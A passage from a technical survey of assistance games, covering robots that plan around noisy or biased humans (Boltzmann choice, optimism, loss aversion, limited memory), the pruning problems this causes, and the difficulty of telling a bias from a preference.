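In the matching plan, the robot copies her if she adds bread or tomatoes. If it also adds bread when she waits, the numbers are reversed, (0.973, 0.959). With a perfect human, the two plans were equally good at every belief. With a noisy human, the robot should use the matching plan when it thinks a sandwich is more likely, because that plan gives a human who wants a sandwich two good first actions instead of one.

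Noise also makes the robot's inferences less certain. If the robot follows the first plan, starts at even odds and sees her wait, the probability it assigns to the sandwich rises to 99.6 percent. If she chose without noise, it would rise to 100 percent.

Under Boltzmann choice, the number of actions listed affects how reliable the human appears. With $\beta = 5$, a human choosing between one action worth 1 and one worth 0 errs 0.7 percent of the time. Her error rate rises to 2 percent with three worthless alternatives and 40 percent with a hundred. A planner that lists the same action under several names therefore miscalculates her error rate. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in a block-building task by counting placements as a single action if they differ only in the structure's position or orientation.

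Malik and colleagues tested how much a robot gains by planning for noise, using a simulation with three ingredients and four recipes. When the simulated human was Boltzmann-rational, a robot that had planned for a Boltzmann-rational human prepared the right meal 96.9 percent of the time, and one that had planned for a perfectly rational human did so 96.1 percent of the time. That difference is small compared with the variation between trials.

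### A robot that decides again at every belief

Fisac and colleagues had planned for a Boltzmann-rational human a year earlier, using a different method. Fisac and colleagues store a value for each combination of world state, robot belief, human action, robot action and reward parameter. Working backwards from the end, they need three things to agree at each belief:

- the human chooses each action with a Boltzmann probability based on these values;
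- the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using those same probabilities;
- the robot takes the action with the highest expected value at its current belief.

Because of the circular dependence described earlier, the planner has to find a fixed point, meaning a set of values and an interpretation of her actions that are consistent with each other. There may be more than one fixed point, as in the example of the red and blue buttons.

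A belief can take infinitely many values, so Fisac and colleagues solved a two-recipe example on a grid of beliefs. Such grids grow quickly with the number of recipes. If probabilities come in steps of 0.1, the grid has 286 beliefs for four recipes, 3,003 for six and 92,378 for ten.

For four recipes, the robot planned with a modified form of POMDP value iteration. The pair cooked the right meal 29 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 70 percent with $\beta = 2.5$, 97 percent with $\beta = 5$ and every time with a perfect human. With $\beta = 5$, a robot that interpreted the human's actions as those of an expert working alone succeeded only 46 percent of the time.

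Malik and colleagues criticise this work for covering only Boltzmann choice, and say that planning on a grid of beliefs neither guarantees an optimal solution nor scales as well as their own methods. They do not discuss another difference, which is that Fisac and colleagues' robot decides afresh at every belief what is best from then on, whereas a conditional plan fixes the robot's responses in advance and the human reacts to them. The robot can gain by committing itself to a response that will not be the best choice when the time comes, but only if the human is noisy rather than perfect.

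### When help makes mistakes more likely

Malik and colleagues prove that their algorithm is optimal with the maximum, but they give no such proof for the average. The derivation below is original and shows that the guarantee fails for Boltzmann choice.

Let $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ be the human's Q-values, $p_j$ the probability that she chooses action $j$, and $f = \sum_j p_j Q_j$ the expected result. If $Q_j$ rises slightly, $f$ changes at the rate

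$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial Q_j} = p_j\,\big(1 - \beta(f - Q_j)\big)$$

Improving action $j$ increases the human's reward when she chooses it, but also makes her choose it more often. If action $j$ is worse than her average result by more than $1/\beta$, the second effect is larger and the improvement lowers her expected reward.

For example, suppose a cook is about to salt a dish. Salting it correctly is worth 1. If she adds too much, the dish is worth 0 unless the robot rescues it by adding potatoes. With $\beta = 5$, her error rate and expected reward depend on how good the rescued dish would be:

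| Value of the dish after a mistake | Chance of a mistake | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no rescue) | 0.7% | 0.993 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 7.6% | 0.962 |
| 0.75 | 22% | 0.944 |
| 0.9 | 38% | 0.962 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.000 |

If potatoes restore half the dish's value, a robot that always rescues the dish gets 0.962 and one that never does gets 0.993. A rescue would have to restore almost 99 percent of the value to be worth offering. In a single choice between two actions, a Boltzmann-rational human loses at most about $0.28/\beta$ on average, so the robot cannot gain more than that by withholding help. But these losses can add up over many steps.

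The same problem arises in Benavoli and colleagues' model, where the noise is normally distributed. The human makes very bad mistakes so rarely that their expected harm is lower than that of moderately bad ones.

Value iteration can miss the better plan because it has already discarded part of it. After the cook has added too much salt, rescuing the dish is worth 0.5 and leaving it is worth 0. If she salted it correctly, the two plans are worth the same. Leaving the dish is therefore not better at any belief, so the planner drops it. One step earlier, every remaining plan includes the rescue, and the best value the planner can find is 0.962. Malik and colleagues' pseudocode doesn't specify the pruning routine it calls after each step, but any standard routine would drop the plan to leave the dish.

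The averaged update still computes the correct value of every plan it considers, but it may not consider the best one. The result lies between full commitment and a robot that decides afresh at every belief. The planner can still choose a response that is wrong for the belief the robot will hold at that point, as long as the response is best at some other belief. The pseudocode also returns only the robot's first action. If the robot then plans again from its new belief, it abandons any commitment in the original plan, and the human's predictions about it turn out wrong.

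One remedy is to discard a plan only if another plan has exactly the same alpha-vector. This is safe because the human's Q-values stay the same, but it leaves far more plans to consider.

Ordinary pruning is safe for any kind of noise under which the human's expected result is a convex function of her Q-values and never falls when one of her options improves. By convexity, some weighted sum of the Q-values equals her expected result at the current values and never exceeds it elsewhere. The weights are nonnegative, so they define a belief for the robot after each of her actions. At that belief, some kept plan is worth at least as much as the discarded one. Switching to that plan can't lower the weighted sum, and since her expected result is never below that sum, switching can't lower her expected result either.

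The maximum meets both conditions. So does the human who picks at random a fixed fraction of the time. Boltzmann choice fails the first.

This leaves Malik and colleagues' four theorems in different positions:

- Theorem 1, on optimality, depends on the maximum and does not extend to Boltzmann choice.
- Theorem 2, on the cost of each step, does carry over.
- Theorem 3 limits the error of an approximate planner that works with a sample of beliefs. Its proof holds the human's choice probabilities fixed while comparing value functions, but a noisy human's probabilities change with those values.
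- Theorem 4 concerns a planner that simulates many possible futures. Its proof has the human pick the action with the highest estimated value, so it too covers only the maximising human.

### The same flaw in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn from rewards, had already found a related fault in Boltzmann averaging. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi and Littman, 2016) shows that it can turn two lists of values into results that are further apart than the largest difference between matching entries. An averaging method that never does this is called a non-expansion, and this property ensures that repeated updates settle on a single answer.

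Asadi and Littman built a problem with two states and two actions in which Boltzmann averaging has two different stable answers for some values of $\beta$. With $\beta = 16.55$, a standard learning algorithm kept jumping between them.

Their paper is about convergence and doesn't involve a human partner, but the formula above links the two problems. The rates at which $f$ changes with each Q-value always add up to 1. If one of them is negative, the others must add up to more than 1, so a small change in the Q-values can produce a larger change in $f$. Boltzmann averaging therefore fails to be a non-expansion exactly where improving an option can lower the expected reward.

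Asadi and Littman propose an alternative that they call mellowmax:

$$\mathrm{mm}_\omega(Q) = \frac{1}{\omega} \log\Big(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{j} \exp(\omega\, Q_j)\Big)$$

Here $\omega$ plays a similar role to $\beta$. Mellowmax is a non-expansion and never falls when one of the values rises. It is also convex, so ordinary pruning would be safe with it. However, as *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) points out, mellowmax does not directly specify how often to choose each action, so replacing the Boltzmann average with it doesn't guarantee that a planner computes the expected reward of a noisy human.

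### Would a real cook be more careful?

The case for leaving the dish alone depends on the cook's error rate falling from 7.6 to 0.7 percent once she knows that the robot won't help. A mistake lowers the reward by 0.5 with the rescue and by 1 without it, so withholding the rescue is better only if it more than halves her error rate. If she errs because she misread a label, knowing the robot's plans won't change her error rate. At a steady error rate of 5 percent, the expected reward is 0.975 if the robot rescues the dish and 0.95 if it doesn't.

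People probably take more care over an allergen than over a garnish, so it is realistic to assume that the stakes have some effect on how often they err, but the evidence is thin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mainly when little is at stake, which they describe as a very simple kind of suboptimality, and they give no data on people. Malik and colleagues' pilot study can't settle the question either, because every success earned the same score.

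Some errors have little to do with stakes. Wängberg and colleagues doubt that Boltzmann choice is often a natural assumption. They mention stock trading in milliseconds, where a person can't process the data in time however much money is involved. A more dangerous road would not make the toddler in the car a better judge of driving. Benavoli and colleagues note that a person choosing between options she cannot compare may choose differently each time. Raising the stakes would not make such options easier to compare.

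The robot's threat to let an oversalted dish go to waste works only if the cook believes it, even if she is careful. Once the dish is too salty, a robot that shares her reward has every reason to add potatoes. If she expects it to do so, she errs 7.6 percent of the time and the pair gets 0.962. The pair gets 0.993 only if the robot can convince her beforehand that it won't rescue the dish, and then lets the dish go to waste on the rare occasions when she slips, even though this no longer does any good. Economists call a similar problem the Samaritan's dilemma, in which the prospect of help makes people less careful.

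The calculation also leaves out the effort her extra care takes. A person would make Boltzmann choices if she weighed the value of her actions against the effort of choosing more precisely than at random. This effort is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between her choice probabilities and random choice, divided by $\beta$. If the shared reward includes it, the value of her choice is the mellowmax of her Q-values with $\omega = \beta$. Her choice probabilities follow the same formula, but the robot's ranking of the two plans in the salting example reverses, because leaving the dish is now worth 0.863 and rescuing it is worth 0.877.

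## Models of bounded choice and what each demands of the planner

A Boltzmann-rational cook errs at random, more often when little is at stake. But people make many systematic errors, such as grabbing the nearer reward, counting on good luck and fearing losses more than they value gains. A robot that models these errors can plan around them, though some models add far more computation than others.

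### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, put many biases into a common form. A person who acts alone and plans perfectly satisfies the Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big(r_\theta(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

where $V(s)$ is the most she can expect to earn from state $s$ and $r_\theta$ is the reward for a single step. Chan and colleagues change one part of the equation at a time. Each change has a parameter that sets the strength of the bias.

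| Bias | Part of the equation that changes | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann noise | The maximum | She picks better actions more often, but not always |
| Illusion of control | The transition probabilities | She treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| Optimism or pessimism | The transition probabilities | She overrates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Loss aversion | The reward | Losses weigh more with her than gains |
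| Attention to peaks | The sum of reward and future value | She cares about the best moment, not the total |
| Short horizon | The discount factor, or the number of steps | She ignores distant rewards |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The discounting rule | Early delays put her off more than later ones |

An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows with its value, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

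$$T_\omega(s' \mid s, a) \propto T(s' \mid s, a)\,\exp\big(\omega\,(r_\theta(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s'))\big)$$

With $\omega = 2$, a fair coin flip between 1 and 0 looks to her like an 88 percent chance of 1. A negative $\omega$ makes her a pessimist. The illusion of control also distorts probabilities, but it does so by raising each one to a power, so it overstates the chance of likely outcomes, whether good or bad. With a power of 2, an 80 percent chance becomes 94 percent.

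A loss-averse person replaces each reward $r$ with

$$f_c(r) = \begin{cases} \log(1+r) & \text{if } r \ge 0 \\ -c\,\log(1+|r|) & \text{if } r < 0 \end{cases}$$

With $c = 2$, she is indifferent between taking and refusing a coin flip that wins 3 or loses 1, although it is worth 1 on average. With any larger $c$, she refuses it.

For hyperbolic discounting, Chan and colleagues use

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\frac{r_\theta(s, a, s') + V(s')}{1 + k\,V(s')}$$

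With $k = 1$, a reward of 1 is worth 1/2 after one step of delay, 1/3 after two and 1/4 after three. The first step removes half of the value and the third removes a quarter of what is left, whereas an ordinary discount factor removes the same fraction at every step. However, this equation can't reproduce the best-known effect of hyperbolic discounting, in which a person plans to wait for a larger reward and then gives in when a smaller one comes close. Applying the equation repeatedly gives a reward $R$ that is $t$ steps away the value $R/(1+ktR)$, so two rewards keep the same ranking as both draw nearer.

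### Two sets of values for one plan

Malik and colleagues' generalised update works unchanged for a human whose only fault is noise, whether she makes Boltzmann choices or is epsilon-greedy, acting at random a fixed fraction of the time.

Optimism and loss aversion cause more trouble. The update uses one set of Q-values both to predict what the human will do and to score the result. An optimist acts on values that are wrong, so the planner needs her values for the prediction and the true ones for the score. Malik and colleagues do not treat this case, and the following extension is original. Each plan $\sigma = (a^R, v)$ gets a second alpha-vector, $\tilde\alpha_\sigma$, which lists what the human expects from the plan in each state:

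$$\tilde Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \tilde\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

$$\tilde\alpha_\sigma(s) = \tilde R(s) + \tilde\gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid \tilde Q_H)\; \tilde Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid \tilde Q_H)\; Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma)$$

The tildes mark probabilities, rewards and discounting as she perceives them. Hyperbolic discounting changes the form of the second line because it does not use a constant discount factor. In the last line, she chooses an action using her distorted values, but what it earns depends on the true values. If she has no bias, the two vectors are equal and the update reduces to the original.

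Suppose she is making an omelette. If she tosses it, half the time it comes out perfect and is worth 1, and half the time it lands on the floor and is worth 0. If she folds it with a spatula, it is always worth 0.7. The robot can hand her a light pan, which allows either method, or a heavy pan that she can't toss. An optimist with $\omega = 2$ values the toss at 0.88, so she tosses whenever she has the light pan. Handing her the light pan is therefore worth 0.88 by her estimate but actually worth 0.5, while handing her the heavy pan is worth 0.7 by her estimate and in fact.

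A planner that keeps both her values and the true values correctly chooses the heavy pan. It would hand her the light pan if it kept only her values, and would rate the two pans equally if it kept only the true values, because it would then expect her to fold the omelette in either one.

The second vector roughly doubles the work for each plan, which is a modest increase, but its effect on pruning is more serious. A milder optimist, with $\omega = 0.5$, values the toss at 0.62 and folds the omelette. If the robot offers to turn a dropped omelette into a snack worth 0.3, the toss looks worth 0.71 to her, so she tosses, and the true average falls from 0.7 to 0.65. As with the oversalted dish, the robot does better if it can commit to withholding help. This cook has no noise and always takes the action that looks best to her, so ordinary pruning is safe for a maximising human only if she maximises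 the true values.

The planner can still prune safely among plans that share the same human vector. Swapping one of these for another doesn't change the human's earlier choices, so a swap that is better at the robot's belief can't make the overall plan worse. But few plans will have exactly the same vector, so the planner has to keep many more of them.

Modeling a human with a short horizon takes even more vectors. A human who looks three steps ahead now will look three steps ahead again at the next step, but her current valuation depends on what she could earn over the two steps from there. For a horizon of $h$ steps, the planner needs $h$ vectors for each plan, including the true one.

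### Biases that make planning easier

All this extra work is needed because the human's distorted values depend on what the robot will do later. If she ignores the robot's future actions, the planner can treat her as part of the environment and solve an ordinary POMDP. Pruning is safe again, because changing a later robot plan can't change what she does now. A severe limitation can therefore be easier to plan for than a mild one. The planner needs no second vector for a cook who thinks only about the immediate reward, but it needs five vectors for each plan if she looks five steps ahead and takes the robot's plan into account.

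Modeling fatigue or forgetting keeps this structure but enlarges the state. If a cook's $\beta$ falls as she tires, the planner can add her level of fatigue to the hidden state. With five levels, there are five times as many states, and the robot has to infer both what she wants and how tired she is from the same actions.

Limited memory is harder to handle, because a forgetful person no longer knows the state of the world. *More Than Irrational* models this with a simulated person in a T-shaped maze. She can look at an object in a side room and must then walk to the arm of the T that contains a matching one. At each step, each of her memories of the object disappears with a fixed probability. She acts sensibly given her memory, so her behaviour changes with that probability. At 40 percent, she looks at the object for longer before setting off. At 70 percent, she sometimes goes back to check,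 and at 100 percent, she guesses without looking at all.

A helper has to track what the person might remember, but the number of possible memories grows with every step, so the computation needed for exact tracking grows as $|S|^t\, t!$ after $t$ steps. *More Than Irrational* instead uses a particle filter, which follows a sample of possible memories and forgetting rates and gives more weight to those that explain the person's latest action. After 100 steps in simulation, the estimated forgetting rate was on average within 0.009 of the true one. An assistant trained on these estimates mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The simulation favoured the method because the helper knew the maze, the goal and how memories faded.

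### A human who misjudges the robot

In the generalised update, even a very noisy cook predicts the robot's behaviour perfectly. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead proposes a robot that models each person as having her own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about what others will do, and as acting partly from habit and partly by Boltzmann choice.

Level-k reasoning is a widely used model of imperfect forecasting. A level-0 player ignores the other player, a level-1 player best-responds to a level-0 partner, a level-2 player best-responds to a level-1 partner, and so on. In the two-step kitchen game, the cook who adds anything her recipe still lacks is at level 0, and the matching plan, in which the robot copies her, is a best response to her. The cook who expects that plan, and so starts with tomatoes if she wants soup, is at level 2. The matching plan is still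 a best response to her, so the robot gains nothing here by reasoning further.

The human's and robot's policies depend on each other, and level-k reasoning resolves this circularity by stopping after a fixed number of steps. At each level, the imagined partner's policy is already fixed, so the player faces a single-agent problem. This helps the planner only if it knows how many steps the human takes.

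Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan (2026), in *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation*, estimate the human's level of reasoning while she and the robot move the same machine. Their method computes five candidate human policies before the task. The first is for a human who plans as if the robot contributed nothing, and each later one is a best response to the robot policy computed just before it. During the task, the robot repeatedly simulates where the machine would have gone under each candidate and measures the gap between that path and the real one. A candidate's probability falls exponentially with its accumulated gap. The robot doesn't need a sensor for the human's force because it observes the force's effect on the machine.

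The robot then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all five candidates. In a simulated stabilisation task, the resulting cost was 40 percent lower than when the robot responded to the most likely candidate, and 27.5 percent lower than when it averaged the stored responses to all five. The robot's effort fell steeply, while the human's rose by 4 to 8 percent. It is unclear how much of the gain came from using the whole distribution, because the formula for the robot's action depends only on the average force it expects from the human. The two alternatives also replayed stored policies, whereas the new method optimised its action again at each step.

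In a second simulation, with a robot arm, the estimator identified the most frequent level for all three simulated humans, but often with low confidence. One human used the level-3 policy 83 percent of the time, yet after a minute the robot gave that level a probability of only 36 percent. Every simulated human drew her actions from the same five candidate policies the robot was considering, whereas a real person might match none of them. The robot knew the goal. In an assistance game, it would also have to work out whether an odd movement reflected shallow reasoning or a different goal.

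### Rationality that changes with the situation

People are better at some decisions than others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant $\beta$ with a function $\beta(s)$ of the state. The generalised update can use this function with almost no extra computation, because it only has to look up $\beta(s)$ in each state.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* points out that when $\beta$ varies between states, the robot gains by choosing states in which the human's $\beta$ is larger. In the off-switch example, acting at once was worth 0.6. Suppose the human has a $\beta$ of 1 late at night and 3 in the morning. Letting her decide is then worth 0.53 at night and 0.75 in the morning. If the robot must decide at night, it should act without her. If it can wait until morning, it should wait and let her decide, provided that the delay reduces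 the value of her decision by less than about a fifth.

$\beta(s)$ is difficult to learn from behaviour. In Lerner's model, the probability of a course of action depends only on the cost of each state multiplied by $\beta(s)$, so a careful person who cares little about a state behaves just like a careless person who cares a lot. Lerner proposes observing several people who share a goal but err in different places. The evidence so far is slight. Lerner recovered the parameters of simulated agents in a small grid world, but did not carry out the planned tests on recordings of 88 people playing a cooking game.

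Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, go further and give each judgement its own $\beta$. They work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second language model estimates how likely each choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the training gives suspect choices a lower $\beta$ and so less weight. The estimate depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question keeps her full influence. When biased choices outnumbered sound ones by three to one in the training data, the resulting models favoured biased answers less than models trained with a constant $\beta$.

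A robot can also choose its actions to find out where a person's limits lie. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider an assistant that proposes changes to something like a piece of code, which the user accepts or rejects. Large changes are harder to check, so she accepts with probability

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\kappa\,[\Delta V - \rho\, g(d)]\big)}$$

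Here $\Delta V$ is how much she would gain, $d$ is the size of the change, $g(d)$ is the burden of checking it, $\rho$ is how strongly that burden affects her, and $\kappa$ plays the role of $\beta$. She reacts only to the current proposal, so the assistant faces a POMDP in which both her preferences and her limits are hidden.

A rejection is ambiguous because she may dislike the change or be unable to check it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the proposal that reveals most about $\rho$ is one she will probably reject. In their example $\Delta V = d$, $g(d) = d^2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, so she is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2. The most informative size is about 3, which she would accept 17 percent of the time. An assistant that always makes the proposal she is most likely to accept therefore learns less about $\rho$. In simulations where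 checking was the main obstacle, a planner that looked two proposals ahead did better than planners that ignored the difficulty of checking or looked only one ahead.

### What biased behaviour reveals

Chan and colleagues tested whether a robot learns most from a perfectly rational person, using 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. The reward parameter consisted of three numbers with four possible values each, giving 64 combinations. Simulated people with different biases produced sequences of 3, 15 or 30 actions, and a robot that knew the type and strength of the bias updated its belief about the parameter by Bayes' rule. The score was the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the robot gave to the true parameter, so lower is better. A robot that learned nothing would score about 4.16.

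With enough data, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the robot learned more than from the rational person. With each bias at its most helpful strength, strong optimism was the most informative, followed by a distorted sense of control and mild Boltzmann noise. At many other strengths, especially extreme ones, the robot learned less.

Biased people can be more informative because their behaviour varies more with what they want. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and its driver had one of four preferences about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged much the same way whatever her preference, so the robot learned almost nothing about it. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. Her behaviour gave the robot about as much information as ruling out two of the four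 preferences.

Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage of noise can be arbitrarily large. Suppose one action is worth $\theta > 0$ and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first, so a robot cannot infer the size of $\theta$ from her choices. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability $1/(1+\exp(-\beta\theta))$, so a robot that watches for long enough can work out $\theta$ from how often she takes the other. The robot has to know $\beta$ to do this, because her choices depend only on $\beta\theta$.

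When the robot wrongly modeled biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than its initial belief. In one grid world, a person walks to a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to notice a large one. A robot that attributes her choice to noise concludes that the small reward is worth nearly as much to her as the large one, and it grows more confident each time she repeats the choice.

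The robot's model of the person did not have to be exact. In many cases, the robot did better assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength than using the Boltzmann model. It also did better than with the Boltzmann model when it confused a short horizon with heavy discounting. All of the people in these experiments were simulated, because real people have a mixture of biases and their true reward functions are not available to check the robot's answer against.

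### Telling a bias from a preference

That last difficulty is more than a practical one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever process turns her rewards into behaviour. A robot sees only the behaviour. Even if it knows exactly what she would do in every state, many combinations of reward and planner fit equally well. Take the cook who put too much salt in the dish. The robot could explain everything she does in any of these ways:

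- She wants good food and sometimes makes mistakes.
- She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, including oversalting the dish.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst action.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed rule.

Further observation can't help, because all four explanations predict the same actions. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the human's assumed planner is strange enough. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that for any robot policy, some reward function that fits the human's behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

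The usual remedy in science is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They prove, for any reasonable programming language, that the last three explanations on the list need little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They conjecture that the sensible one is longer, because it also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. They also prove that preferring simplicity doesn't distinguish a reward function from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner choose the worst action instead of the best adds almost nothing to the program.

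They conclude that the robot needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. People routinely recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them, so they must share some of these assumptions. The planners in the earlier sections contain them too. For example, a designer who limits the reward parameter to a list of recipes and requires $\beta$ to be positive has ruled out the cook who wants to ruin her food.

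The experiments by Chan and colleagues suggest that such assumptions need not be exact, since a bias model of roughly the right type often beat the Boltzmann model. They don't show how the robot could discover the type for itself. One way is to start with tasks in which the goal is known. An experimenter who tells people what to aim for can measure their errors directly, as *More Than Irrational* did with its simulated person in the maze. A robot could then apply the measured bias to tasks where it doesn't know the goal, though it would have to assume that people make the same kinds of errors at home as in the laboratory.

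For some biases, even a perfect measurement doesn't settle whether the bias is part of the person's reward. Suppose a person refuses a coin flip that wins 3 or loses 1. If losses hurt her that much, her loss aversion is part of the reward and belongs in both her alpha-vectors and the robot's. If she would consider it a mistake on reflection, it belongs only in hers. A robot that bets on her behalf should refuse the coin flip in the first case and accept it in the second, although she behaves identically in both.

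## When the human teaches through her actions and the robot may misread them

A human may depart from the most efficient action on purpose, to teach the robot. For example, a cook who knows that a robot is trying to work out her recipe may choose an ingredient partly to help it do so. Researchers call such a human pedagogic, and call her literal if she acts as if she were alone. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, while a pragmatic robot assumes that she chooses her actions partly to inform it. A pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot can do far better than a literal pair. But the robot can't see which kind of human it is working with, and researchers disagree about which assumption is safer.

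### Ingredients as messages

In the optimal solution for two recipes, the human waits if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues call this pure signalling, because waiting helps only if the robot knows that she would have added tomatoes if she had wanted soup.

Malik and colleagues compare this with standard inverse reinforcement learning, where the human is literal and the robot knows it. She picks at random among the ingredients her recipe uses. Soup uses all three, and a sandwich uses only bread and meat. If she picks tomatoes, the robot still knows she wants soup. Bread is much weaker evidence, because she would pick it half the time for a sandwich and a third of the time for soup, so a robot that starts at even odds ends up only 60 percent sure she wants a sandwich. In simulations with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always cooked the right meal,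 while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

Sometimes the result depends only on how the robot interprets the human's actions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the human wants soup but the robot starts out believing that she wants salad, which needs spinach. On her second turn she waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she had wanted salad, and switches to soup. A literal robot that sees the same actions never works out what she wants.

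### When the robot has the wrong model

Malik and colleagues also tested robots whose model of the human was wrong. In simulations with three ingredients and four recipes, they paired four kinds of human with robots trained for each kind. The table gives the share of meals that were correct, and "noisy" means Boltzmann-rational.

| Actual human | Robot expects pedagogic, rational | Robot expects pedagogic, noisy | Robot expects literal, rational | Robot expects literal, noisy |
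|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, rational | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogic, noisy | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Literal, rational | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Literal, noisy | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The human's behaviour matters much more than the robot's model of it. Averaged over the four robots, success falls from 94 percent with a rational pedagogic human to 41 percent with a noisy literal one. Averaged over the four humans, the best and worst robots are only ten points apart. Teaching also makes noise fairly harmless, since noise lowers average success by about 3 points with a pedagogic human and 29 with a literal one.

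Matching the robot's model to the human clearly helps only with the noisy literal human, where the matched robot gets 48 percent and the next best gets 41. Even that gap would take roughly 350 trials per pairing to distinguish from chance. The same robot is the worst partner for the other three humans. With a rational literal human, the matched robot scored slightly lower than one that expected to be taught. A true best response can't do worse on average than another policy, so chance or an approximate planner presumably explains the difference.

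A robot that expected a rational literal human did perfectly with a pedagogic one. The matching plan in the two-step kitchen game has the same property. It suits a literal cook, and a cook who knows the plan can use it to get her meal every time. The robot doesn't have to expect teaching, as long as she can predict its reactions.

A larger follow-up used ten kinds of chooser. Some acted at random 1 or 10 percent of the time, and some were biased towards waiting because they received a bonus of 0.25 each time they waited. This bias is a demanding test because waiting can be a signal. Pedagogic humans again did much better, and their errors again did less damage.

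### Whether people teach

These humans were all simulated. Evidence that real people teach through their actions comes from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented at a conference in 2016. In their model, a teacher imagines a literal observer and favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{literal}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

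Here $j$ is a path, $R$ is the reward function she wants to convey, and $\alpha$ is how strongly she favours the most informative paths.

Their first experiment had sixty online participants, one of whom they excluded, move through a small grid with three possible goals. Some participants earned a bonus for reaching the goal. Others earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one approach fitted that goal better than it fitted the neighbouring goals. Participants who were showing a partner took that approach 1.8 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were simply doing the task.

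In the second experiment, orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, while people who were showing it to a pupil wandered across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes a literal human who is doing the task and not teaching it, recovered the point values more accurately from the teaching routes than from the efficient ones. But the people who produced the teaching routes had been told to teach, and believed that their pupil was another person.

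In the pilot study by Malik and colleagues, twelve people played in the two-step kitchen with virtual robots. They were aged 18 to 25, and ten had a technical background. Each played four games with a robot whose plan assumed a pedagogic human, with two, three, four and five possible recipes, and four more with a robot whose plan assumed a literal human.

The pragmatic robot was more successful across all the games, but the difference was not statistically significant (F(1,11) = 3.67, p = 0.08). The difference depended on the number of recipes (F(1,11) = 16.18, p = 0.002). The pragmatic robot did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Participants rated it higher on every scale, especially fluency and capability (both p < 0.001). Nine of the twelve found it easier to work with, and ten preferred it.

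The five-recipe result is based on twelve games per robot. The ratings have a more serious problem, because the experimenters told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and which was an "observer", and these labels may have influenced the ratings. Participants were also told when to teach, so the study can't show that anyone would do so unprompted. However, many participants said they had behaved similarly with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly whichever robot she had. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary", although in their appendix they also claim "strong evidence" for the cooperative approach.

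### A limit on what a literal robot can learn

A literal robot can fail even if the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a hint of this in simulations where a human steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were valuable. The robot later lost the least reward when it had expected a moderately noisy human. When it expected a flawless expert, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the human could not show it which one was hers.

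Lazarski and Fernández Fisac turn this into an exact limit, which they call an inference ceiling. Suppose the human's true goal is $\theta^*$, the only rival is $\theta'$, and she takes an action that is optimal for both. A perfectly rational literal human chooses at random among her optimal actions. If the true goal has $k$ of them and the rival has $m$, with $k \le m$, she takes this action with probability $1/k$ under the true goal and $1/m$ under the rival. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's new belief in the true goal:

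$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) = \frac{m\, b(\theta^*)}{m\, b(\theta^*) + k\, b(\theta')}$$

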